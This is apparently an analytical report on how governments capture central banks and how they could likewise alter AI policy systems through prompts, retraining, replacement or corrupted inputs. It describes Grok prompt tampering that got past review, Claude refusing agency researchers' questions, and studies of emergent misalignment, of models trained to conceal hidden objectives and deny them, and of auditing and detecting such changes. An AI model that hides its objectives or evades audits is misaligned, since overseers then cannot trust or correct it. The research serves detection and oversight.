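Surveys pick up slower changes. Bolhuis and colleagues found that forecasters' long-term inflation expectations rose by about 1 percentage point more than in a comparison group in the two years after the political appointment of an unorthodox governor, but did not change after that of an orthodox one. Of the 50 political changes in the data, 32 brought in an orthodox governor, so long-term expectations would not have revealed most of them. Missing those cases matters less because they were also less harmful.

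### Turkey in March 2021

Erdoğan dismissed Naci Ağbal on a Saturday. When trading resumed on Monday, 22 March, the lira fell as much as 15%, then recovered to about 9% below Friday's level. The ten-year government bond yield jumped 483 basis points to 18.89%, according to Bloomberg's *Turkish Markets Slide as Agbal's Exit Stokes Lira Turmoil*. The Armenian news site 1lurer (2021) reported that the yearly cost of insuring Turkish debt rose from 305 to 464 basis points. If investors expected to lose 60% in a default, those prices implied that the yearly risk of default rose from about 5% to about 8%.

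This was a timely warning of what Kavcıoğlu would do. He did not cut rates for another six months, and inflation rose sharply only after the cuts began. A saver or company that moved out of lira that Monday, even after the 9% fall, avoided much larger losses later in the year.

The lira's exchange rate did not warn of Ağbal's dismissal. Bloomberg reported that the lira had been the year's best currency for the carry trade, in which investors borrow where interest rates are low and lend where they are high. It rose 3% after Ağbal's last rate increase, two days before he lost his job. Erdoğan had already removed two governors since July 2019, and the bank's response to inflation had been weak for about a decade. Investors still treated Ağbal's appointment as a real change, and they lost money when it turned out to be temporary.

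The size of the fall is also hard to interpret. A broker quoted in The New Arab's *Turkish markets sink after Erdogan fires top banker* blamed it on fears that Turkey would stop investors from taking their money out. Those fears would weaken the currency even if nobody had changed their inflation forecast.

Surveys reacted much more slowly. In October 2022, when inflation in Turkey was already above 85%, professional forecasters still greatly underestimated how much prices would rise over the next year. Drechsel found a similar delay among American forecasters after presidents pressured the Federal Reserve.

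### The United States in 2025 and 2026

American market prices moved much less. In April 2025, after Trump attacked Powell and talked of removing him, the dollar and share prices fell and long-term yields rose. But Trump had announced sweeping tariffs earlier that month, and the investment manager Federated Hermes attributes that spring's "sell America" trade to the tariffs.

The event of 16 July is easier to interpret. Reports that Trump was about to fire Powell pushed the dollar down and long-term yields up, but most of the move reversed within about an hour, after Trump said a dismissal was "highly unlikely". When he tried to fire Lisa Cook in August, short-term yields fell and 30-year yields rose slightly. Capture should produce this pattern, but the changes were small. Invesco's *Markets take Supreme Court tariff ruling, US-Iran tensions in stride* argues that if investors had seen a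 real threat to the Fed in such episodes, breakeven inflation would have risen, and it did not.

On Sunday, 11 January 2026, Powell revealed that the Justice Department had threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony about a building renovation. Reuters' *Bond yields ease off earlier highs as market gauges Fed risk* (2026) gives prices for the next day:

- The ten-year yield rose by up to 3.6 basis points, but by the time of the report it was up only 0.6, at 4.177%.
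- Five-year breakeven inflation rose from 2.335% to 2.357%.
- The probability of a rate cut in March, as implied by futures prices, slipped from 27.6% to 26.1%. Investors who expected Trump to take control of the Fed should have thought a cut more likely.

The dollar weakened, but share prices ended the day higher. Newsquawk's *US Market Wrap* (2026) attributes the rise in long-term yields to a higher term premium. It notes a similar reaction to earlier reports that Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, might become chairman, so investors distinguished between possible chairmen.

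The Justice Department dropped its investigation in April, and in September the Fed raised rates under Warsh. On the evidence so far, the investors who stayed calm in January were right, and the brief market moves of 2025 were false alarms. That assessment could change if Trump removes Cook and gains a more compliant Board.

Some evidence suggests that Trump's second term has worried investors in a way that earlier pressure on the Fed did not. *Jawboning the Fed* (Baretti, Collodel and Zacché, 2026) found that public calls for lower rates since 1988 have weakened the dollar without making markets more volatile. It also describes preliminary work by Frankovic and Karau, in which Trump's second-term interventions raised gold prices and expected volatility and lowered both share prices and the dollar. Expectations of lower interest rates would normally raise share prices, so the fall suggests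 that investors see a wider risk to American assets. However, gold and volatility respond to too many other things to be reliable warnings of capture.

### Hungary's slow takeover

Hungary had no single-day market shock like Turkey's on 22 March 2021. The forint barely moved when Fidesz filled four seats on the Monetary Council in March 2011. The ten-year bond yield rose to around 10% in January 2012, just after parliament passed the new central bank law. But the euro area was in crisis, Hungary had just lost its investment-grade credit rating, and the government's loan talks had broken down, so an observer could not have separated the law's effect on yields from the effects of these other events.

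When Orbán gained control of the central bank in 2013, most market signals pointed away from capture. The forint did lose about 4% against the euro in the first quarter, as Matolcsy took over. But the ten-year yield had fallen to about 6% by then, and it was below 4% by the end of 2014. Investors correctly expected inflation to stay low, and those who bought the bonds did well. They were pricing inflation and default, neither of which depended much on who controlled the bank in those years. Market prices also didn't reveal the transfers to the bank's foundations. The useful warning about those came from the bank's own supervisory board.

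This kind of miss may be common. If populist governments prefer changing the law to dismissing governors, as Scheurer and colleagues found, investors may have no sudden event to react to.

The table classifies each episode by what a watcher would have learned about government control of the bank.

| Episode | Signal | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1989 | Bond yields up 15 basis points | Fraser introduced inflation targeting | False alarm |
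| Argentina, December 2009 | Bonds rallied | The Treasury took the reserves | Miss |
| Hungary, 2013 | Small fall in the forint, lower yields | Orbán's choices filled the council | Miss |
| Turkey, March 2021 | Lira down 9%, ten-year yield up 4.8 points | Rate cuts six months later | Timely warning |
| Turkey, 2022, surveys | Forecasts rose, but by too little | Inflation had already surged | Late warning |
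| United States, 2025 | Brief falls in the dollar, higher long-term yields | Powell and Cook stayed | False alarms so far |
| United States, January 2026 | Almost no change in yields | The investigation ended | Correctly calm so far |

The only timely warning came after the most public dismissal. These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so we cannot estimate a success rate from the table.

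### How much an alarm is worth

Even a fairly good signal produces mostly false alarms when capture is rare. Suppose that a central bank has a 5% chance of capture in any year, and that a signal goes off in 60% of the years with a capture and 10% of the years without one. These numbers are illustrative. In 1,000 years of data from many countries, there would be 50 captures and 950 other years. The signal would go off in 30 of the capture years and 95 of the others. The chance that an alarm means capture is therefore

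30 ÷ (30 + 95) = 24%

An alarm raises the probability of capture from 5% to 24%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to conclude that capture has occurred. Without an alarm, the probability falls to 2.3% (20 ÷ 875).

The answer depends heavily on how common capture is. Based on the changes of governor that Bolhuis and colleagues classed as political, a central bank has about a 1.8% chance of such a change each year in an advanced economy and 10.6% in an emerging market. Not every such change is a capture, but these figures give a plausible range.

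| Yearly chance of capture | After an alarm | With no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 24% | 2.3% |
| 10.6% | 42% | 5.0% |

The same fall in the currency should therefore worry people about four times as much in a typical emerging market as in a rich country.

A second alarm with the same error rates would raise the probability from 24% to 65% if it were independent of the first. But the lira, Turkish bonds and default insurance all moved on the same Monday in response to the same news, so they were close to one signal. Household surveys are more independent but slower.

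### Calm prices and expected retreats

Prices can also move little because investors expect a sell-off to stop the government. Suppose that firing the head of the central bank would raise the ten-year yield by 100 basis points. In one country, there is a 10% chance that the president will do it however investors react, so the yield rises by 10 basis points. In another, the chance would be 30% if the yield did not move, but it falls by 2 percentage points for each basis point the yield rises. The yield rises by 10 basis points there too, because that rise cuts the chance to 10%, which justifies a rise of exactly 10 basis points. Prices are identical in the two countries, even though the second president is much keener to take control and is deterred only by the bond market's reaction.

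Sometimes no price is consistent with how the president would respond to it. If the second president ignored any rise in the yield below 20 basis points but always retreated at 20 or more, investors who expected him to retreat would have no reason to push the yield up. But if the yield didn't rise, he would again have a 30% chance of acting, so the yield should rise by 30 basis points, which would make him retreat.

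Bond, Goldstein and Prescott set out this problem in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010) for decision-makers such as a bank regulator or a company's board, who watch the share price before intervening. Bernanke and Woodford had made a related argument in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997). If a central bank responded to private inflation forecasts so well that they always matched its target, the forecasts would no longer contain the information it needed to respond.

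Something like this may have happened in January 2026. On Kalshi, a prediction market, the implied chance that Powell would lose the chairmanship early rose from 8% to 16.5% and then fell back to about 8%. Econbrowser's *Bond Yields and Dollar and Odds on Powell* (2026) attributes the fall to a slight White House retreat after a few Republican senators objected and the bond market reacted. It also attributes some of the recovery in bond prices to bets on such a retreat. If so, the tiny change in yields is weak evidence that the Fed was safe. A survey could partly avoid this problem by asking forecasters how likely a dismissal would be if investors did not react.

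### Prices and statistics that governments control

Governments can also suppress the signals directly. Bloomberg cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that Turkish banks spent more than $100 billion of the country's reserves supporting the lira in 2020. State banks sold dollars again on the Monday after Ağbal's dismissal, so the 9% fall understates how badly investors wanted to leave. From mid-2022 the central bank held the lira nearly steady for a year, and rules that forced commercial banks to buy government bonds pushed the ten-year yield down to around 10% by the end of 2022. Both prices looked reassuring then, even though inflation was 64%.

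Intervention also shows up in reserves and black-market exchange rates. A central bank that defends its currency loses reserves, and in Turkey the fall in net reserves was far more informative than the exchange rate. After Argentina restricted purchases of dollars in 2011, the black-market rate reflected pressure on the peso that the official rate did not. These measures are harder to interpret, since reserves also fall when a country repays debt or imports more energy.

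False statistics distort breakeven inflation because it depends on the official price index. Suppose investors expect true inflation of 25% but expect the statistics office to publish 10%. Indexed bonds will compensate them for only 10%, so breakeven inflation will be close to 10%. Surveys of professional forecasters have the same problem when they ask for predictions of the official figure. Argentina's index was false for years, and independent price data were the only good check on it.

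As in Turkey, a gap between households' and forecasters' inflation expectations may partly reflect distrust of the official index. A sudden widening of the gap is more informative than its size, but it could equally be due to higher food or petrol prices.

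## How the objectives of AI systems have been changed in practice and in experiments

No known AI system has legal authority like that of an independent central bank. Diella comes closest in name. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it in September 2025 as his minister for public procurement. It began as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Rama said it had no personal interests and would free public tenders of corruption.

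Diella has much less power than its title suggests. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that Diella will not handle procurement alone. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running it. In December 2025 prosecutors put the head of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the project a smokescreen for embezzlement. The arrest does not show that anyone tampered with Diella's output, but the suspect ran the agency best placed to do so.

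The actress Anila Bisha has also sued over Diella's use of her face and voice. She says she agreed to appear only as the website's assistant. A Tirana court refused to suspend Diella while her case continues, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). Rama was still promoting Diella at the United Nations in September 2026 (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026).

A growing number of central banks use AI to streamline their operations, but few may be ready to let it set interest rates, according to Kihara, a Reuters journalist. The evidence on how people change AI objectives therefore comes from chatbots, government rules and contracts, and experiments.

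### How developers set and change a model's behaviour

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. There are five main ways to set or change what it does:

1. **Training data:** The developer trains the model to predict a vast collection of text. What the collection includes and omits affects what the model treats as normal or true.
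2. **Reward:** The model answers many questions, and people or another model score the answers. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.
3. **Fine-tuning:** Someone trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This is the usual form of retraining.
4. **Standing instructions:** The operator places a text called the system prompt before every conversation. The weights stay the same.
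5. **Replacement:** The operator connects the service to a different model.

The times in the table are rough.

| Method | Who can use it | Time needed | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | Months | A new model, usually with few details of the data |
| Reward | The developer | Days to weeks | Different answers |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, some customers, or anyone if the weights are public | Hours to days | Different answers, perhaps under the same name |
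| System prompt | Whoever runs the service | Minutes | Different answers, and the new text if the operator publishes it |
| Replacement | Whoever runs the service | Minutes for a chatbot, months for a complex system | A new name, if the operator announces it |

Fine-tuning can take little material. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave models hidden behaviours with 6,000 sample conversations each, half of them ordinary.

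A system prompt is even shorter. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces the system prompt for Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Much of it concerns subscriptions and prices. One line lets Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. The prompt also instructs Grok not to mention these guidelines unless the user asks about them.

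### The changes to Grok

In February 2025 Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

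In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies. Neowin reported that xAI did not name the person responsible but said they had got around its review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its checks and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

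Outsiders cannot check xAI's explanation, which The Decoder (2025) compared with the one the company gave in February. Even if it is true, unapproved changes had reached the public twice within three months.

Musk also tried to change Grok openly. On 21 June he asked X users for "divisive facts" to train it on, meaning claims that were politically incorrect but true, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). In early July xAI added a line to Grok's prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts and removed the line, and later blamed a code update that had been live for 16 hours. xAI was by then publishing the prompts, so outsiders could see when the line was added and removed.

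They cannot do the same for training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put the same conversations about abortion to Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. xAI may have intended the change, or other training decisions may have caused it as a side effect. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

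Grok's case is limited evidence about how an AI system with a role in government could be changed. Nobody had to act on Grok's answers, and many users were ready to publicise the strangest ones within minutes. A system that advised a finance ministry might have only a few dozen readers, and a small, consistent bias in its advice would be much harder to notice than Grok's praise for Hitler.

### Government rules for AI answers

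On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. According to the order, ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion make answers less accurate.

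In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies must also ask suppliers to provide documents about how their models work and to give users a way to report bad answers. A supplier that breaks the terms can lose the contract and may have to pay for removing its model.

A government can reasonably refuse models with a hidden political slant. But the administration that buys the model also judges whether it is neutral. A company may also find it cheaper to change a model for everyone than to keep a separate federal version. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any company has made such a change, for the same reason that they could not explain the change in Grok.

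China regulates AI services offered to the public as well as the government's own purchases. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to subvert state power. The government says the rules protect national security and the public interest while letting the industry develop. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the problem, for example by retraining the model, and report it to the authorities.

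A 2024 Chinese technical standard sets numerical targets for how models answer questions. Providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on a second list, which includes questions about China's political system. A provider therefore cannot comply by making the model refuse all political questions. The public can read these targets but cannot see how companies train their models to meet them.

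### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed with Anthropic over who sets the limits on the use of Anthropic's model Claude. The Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Department said it had no plans for either, but would not let a supplier restrict lawful operations.

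On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that let his department bar contractors from using its products. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a mission.

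*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a California judge struck down Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under one law, calling it "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person". But the courts also disagreed about motive, as the appeals court's majority found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order, not its public advocacy.

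The majority also held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access the model afterwards. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In mid-November Anthropic was challenging the ruling, and the second designation was still in force. The Department could not retrain Claude itself and Anthropic would not change the terms, so the Department was replacing Claude.

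### A simulated Fed under pressure

In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulated the Fed's rate-setting committee with 12 copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Each copy imitates a real member, using a written persona based on that member's career and speeches. The simulated members receive the economic data available at the time, discuss it and state their preferred rates. The chairman then proposes a rate and the members vote. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates.

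Kazinnik and Sinclair first tested the simulation on 218 real meetings from 2000 to June 2026. It came within 25 basis points of the actual rate in 94% of them. A forecast of no change would have done so in 88%, but in the 74 meetings where the Fed changed rates, its average error was 37 basis points, compared with 12.8 for the simulation. GPT-4o could recall most past decisions when asked, which might have helped the simulation. However, the simulation's errors were about the same size for 22 meetings after GPT-4o's training data ended, which is some evidence that its accuracy did not depend on recall.

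In the pressure experiment, the president demands that the July 2026 meeting cut the rate by 100 basis points, to 2.625%. In one version, only the chairman gives in, moving his proposal part or all of the way to that figure. This barely changes the outcome. Even when he proposes the full cut, the other members outvote him and the rate ends at 3.80%, compared with 3.81% without pressure.

In the other version, every member also knows about the demand, and the final rate is about 10 basis points lower on average than under private pressure. When the president demands a rise of 100 basis points instead, the rate goes up by a similar amount. Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that voting rules can block a captured chairman but not public persuasion.

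The simulation's design explains much of the first result. The simulated chairman's proposal changes only after the discussion, so he never argues for the lower rate. But Burns prepared his committee before the vote of December 1971, and even doubtful members went along. The simulated members oppose a proposal that moves only a quarter of the way to the president's figure. The simulation also assumes that the median replaces a failed proposal.

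The second result could reflect how language models respond to a number in their instructions as much as how officials respond to pressure. The models responded similarly to demands for rate cuts and rate rises, which fits that explanation. If the chairman's proposal did not change, publicity lowered the rate by only 2.6 basis points. The results also differ between versions, with political pressure making outcomes more dispersed in the 2025 version and public pressure making them less dispersed in the 2026 version. The simulated members have no careers to protect, so the experiment leaves out one of the main reasons real officials might give in.

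The simulation is better evidence about the models themselves. In a scenario with rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, Kazinnik and Sinclair replaced four of the 12 personas. The policy rate ended the year at 4.06% when the replacements were officials known for favouring high rates, and at 2.38% when they were officials known for favouring low rates. The economic data and the model were the same in both cases, so the difference of 168 basis points came from a few paragraphs of instructions.

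### How narrow retraining spreads

Retraining a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including advice that users electrocute themselves. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent purpose of the examples mattered as well as their content.

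One explanation is that the training strengthens a malicious character already present in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity associated with such a character. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful answers on unrelated subjects from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This is fairly strong evidence that the pattern causes the harmful answers, since the researchers could both prevent and induce them.

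The size of the effect varies widely. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, outside the subject of the training. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

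If bad answers rise from 20% to 60%, for example, Δ is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B may only look resistant, because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual design unchanged. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they cannot say how much the scores would vary between training runs.

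A short test can miss these changes. Models fine-tuned on the flawed code had an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that many earlier studies used, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18.

Fine-tuning on good answers to the same questions had almost no such effect, so retraining does not generally damage a model. Much of this research uses answers that are plainly wrong or harmful. A government's preferred view of a policy question might be neither, and training a model on it could affect the model's other answers less. However, some studies have produced the effect with harmless-looking examples, such as statements of taste in art.

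### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a model's deliberately hidden objective. They trained a model to seek high scores from the system that rewarded it, even by exploiting that system's flaws. They first trained it on invented documents describing such flaws, for instance that the system gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of the flaws and to conceal its objective.

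Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that could examine its weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query it, failed. The sample is small, but the result suggests that this access matters a great deal.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test with 56 models, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviours and had been trained not to admit it. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any was correct. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation and 58% with the best additional tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the tested model to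 continue.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. For models trained on example conversations and then penalised for confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool helped much. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model from 2025, so a newer one would probably do better. Every model tested had a hidden behaviour, so the results do not show how often the investigator would wrongly flag an unaltered model.

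## What the central bank cases predict about AI policy systems

No government is known to have captured an AI policy system, so any forecast rests on analogy with central banks. The analogy is fairly good for the politicians, who would face the same elections and temptations. It is weaker for the institution, because software differs from a central bank governor in ways that can help either the government or the people monitoring the government.

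### The levers and their counterparts

| Lever | Central bank case | Counterpart for an AI policy system |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Turkey, 2019–2021 | Replacing the model |
| Pressure on a sitting governor | Nixon and Burns, 1971–72 | Retraining the model or changing its instructions |
| Changed mandate | Argentina, 2012 | Changing the objective |
| Packed committee | Hungary, 2011–2013 | Choosing the evaluators and training data |
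| Falsified statistics | Argentina, from 2007 | Corrupting the inputs |

Erdoğan removed Naci Ağbal two days after a large rate rise, and the connection was obvious. A political motive for replacing an AI adviser would be easier to hide. Developers release new models every few months and retire old ones, so a ministry would nearly always have a technical reason to switch. Political replacements would probably look like upgrades and tend to follow advice the government disliked. This prediction would be wrong if switches were no more common after unwelcome advice than after welcome advice, or if the new models, given the same inputs, gave advice no closer to what the government wanted. As with governors, a researcher would have to account for performance, since bad advice is a legitimate reason to switch.

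Nixon met or called Burns 34 times in the second half of 1971, and Burns then had to persuade a committee. An official with access to an AI system's prompt could take a few minutes to add a sentence about giving due weight to employment. Governments are therefore likely to use prompt edits more than any other method of influence. They are also likely to complain less in public once they can edit the instructions, just as Erdoğan complained less after 2019. A reliable log would count against these predictions if it showed that officials who attacked a system's advice left its instructions alone for years, even though they could have edited them.

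Argentina's government installed its own central bank governor two years before it rewrote the bank's charter. Turkey's government kept its official 5% inflation target throughout the low-rate experiment. Both cases suggest that a government will first change how much weight an AI system gives to each aim, and will change the system's published objective later or not at all. In the inflation-bias model, raising λ, the weight on output, is enough to raise inflation. A developer can train a model towards a particular trade-off and test the result, while a government can only guess at a banker's λ. The prediction is wrong if large shifts in a system's advice usually follow published changes in its objective.

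Orbán's party filled four seats on Hungary's Monetary Council in March 2011, and those members first outvoted the governor 17 months later. The people who score an AI model's answers would also influence it with a delay, because their scores change the model only at the next round of training. Appointing them is easy to defend, since somebody has to do it. A government could therefore change the model's advice by choosing who scores it, without altering the model directly. This would look less plausible if panels chosen by rival parties gave the same answers nearly the same scores, or if the advice stayed the same after a new panel and a new round of training.

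False statistics can mislead a system that nobody has altered. Suppose the system follows the Taylor rule with a 2% inflation target and no output gap. If true inflation is 25% but the statistics office publishes 10%, the system will recommend a policy rate of 16% instead of 38.5%. Comparing the model with an earlier version would not expose the problem, because the model is the same. Protecting a model better makes its data a more attractive target. This prediction would be wrong if official figures stayed as close to independent measurements after a government adopted a well-protected system as they had been before.

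Taking a central bank's money has no close counterpart for an AI system that only gives advice, but it would matter for one that could approve payments.

The best-supported prediction is that a government blocked from using one lever will try another. Ioannidou and colleagues found this "seesaw effect" across dozens of countries. Most of the other predictions rest on one or two famous episodes.

### Where the analogy fails

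Redrado went to court, Simor published his letter to the prime minister, and Júlia Király resigned and explained why. A model cannot resign, leak or publicly dissent unless someone builds it to. A developer could make a system announce every change to its instructions, but whoever controls the system might be able to remove that feature. The engineers who carry out a change can still refuse or tell a journalist, so some of the protection that once came from a governor's character would depend on technical staff.

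*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could weaken this protection as well. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but a leader whose AI systems could do their work would need it less.

An AI model is harder to influence than Burns was in one respect, because it has no job to lose and no old friendship with the president. A government has to change the model, its instructions or its inputs instead. These are all computer files, and changing a file can leave a record, which a private conversation seldom does. But officials might still influence a model through what they tell it. In Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated Fed, the interest rate moved when the members learned of the president's demand, so a system's operators would need to keep such messages out of its inputs or log them.

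The main advantage of software over a human policymaker is that people can store, compare and restore exact versions of it. Drechsel needed eight decades of data and some disputed assumptions to estimate what the Fed would have done without Nixon's pressure. With an AI policy system, someone could run a copy saved before the pressure began on the same data and see what it would have done. This works only if a body outside the government's control keeps the copy and can run it.

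Restoring the old version of an AI policy system would not bring back trust, because people would know that an office that had changed the system once could do so again. Turkey returned to conventional monetary policy in 2023, but in December 2024 households still expected inflation of 63%.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, compares central banks with a future AI authority far more capable than the people overseeing it. Central banks publish minutes, testify to legislators and can lose their leaders through the appointments process. These checks work separately, so a secretive bank may still have to answer to a legislature. Rost argues that they would all fail together for such an AI, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge its performance. This worry is serious for future systems, but it applies less to a system that recommends interest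 rates today, since economists can check its advice against their own.

Replacing a model changes the source of the government's advice, just as dismissing a governor does. Rost's further view, that replacing personnel has no counterpart when the decision-maker is not a person, is therefore only partly right. But a governor who has watched three predecessors lose the job also has a reason to comply. With AI, that reason applies to the company that supplies the model, which can lose the contract, rather than to the model itself.

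A single model also concentrates the risk. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) points out that a financial authority has many human supervisors, and perhaps only one of them makes a given mistake, but it might use one AI engine for every decision. One alteration to that engine would then affect all the decisions. Burns had to get a rate cut past doubtful colleagues, a check that a single model lacks.

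### How long a hidden change takes to detect

Suppose an outsider sees the interest rate that a system recommends at each meeting and compares it with a forecast of what the unaltered system would recommend. The differences normally average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Then someone secretly changes the system so that it recommends lower rates. The number of decisions the outsider needs is

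n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the size of the hidden shift. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If δ is 0.5 points, n is 7.8, so the outsider needs eight decisions. Halving the shift quadruples the number.

The table's last column applies to an outsider who has no reliable forecast and has to compare the new decisions with an equal number of old ones. The times are based on eight meetings a year.

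| Hidden shift | Decisions needed with a reliable forecast | Decisions needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 8 (1 year) | 16 (2 years) |
| 0.25 points | 32 (4 years) | 63 (8 years) |
| 0.1 points | 197 (25 years) | 393 (49 years) |

A shift of 0.1 points is about the size of the extra effect of publicity in Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation. All these figures are optimistic because they assume that each difference is independent of the previous one. If half of each difference carries over to the next meeting, the outsider needs about three times as many decisions, and even the half-point shift takes three years to detect with a reliable forecast. By then, a government that wanted low rates only for the year before an election would already have had them.

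Most of this noise comes from the economy and from the outsider's forecasting errors, and it disappears when an auditor runs the old and new versions on the same inputs. If each version always gives the same answer to the same question, one differing answer proves that something has changed. If each version's answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, a test on 200 past cases can detect an average shift of about 0.03 points. But the test covers only the cases the auditor tries, so it would miss a change that took effect only before elections unless some of those cases mentioned an approaching election.

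Outsiders can look for changes in a deployed AI service without a copy of the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 services, each offering one model from one provider. They recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely first words or word fragments of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour periods. They found 37 suspected changes in over four months. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they could not share details and two did not reply. In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and running it hourly for a year would cost about $0.14 at the prices of one OpenAI model.

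Many services do not report these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them. It uses prompts for which two possible first words are almost exactly tied. With the model's randomness set to the minimum, most prompts produce the same first word every time, but these prompts sometimes produce one word and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so one of the words stops appearing.

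Neither method can show what changed or why. The first study found nearly one suspected change per service per year, and routine maintenance could explain most of them. An alarm would therefore be weak evidence of political interference. A provider could also learn to recognise the test prompts and return stored answers. An auditor can best use these methods to decide when to ask for both versions.

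### Correction against capture

Voters have no way to correct an AI policy system's mistakes if nobody can alter it, but giving a single office the power to alter it lets that office capture it easily.

Critics of central bank independence stress the first danger. Katz and Miran (2024), writing for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, warn that independence "can also bestow power without accountability". The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* argues that central banks with discretion have a discouraging record, and that reformers should seek accountability and transparency instead.

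Burns's mistakes show why correction matters even when nobody acts in bad faith. In early 1972, overestimating the slack in the economy could have made interest rates look right when they were about two points too low. A system built on that overestimate would have repeated the error until someone retrained it, and it would have continued if the law protected the system's independence by forbidding retraining.

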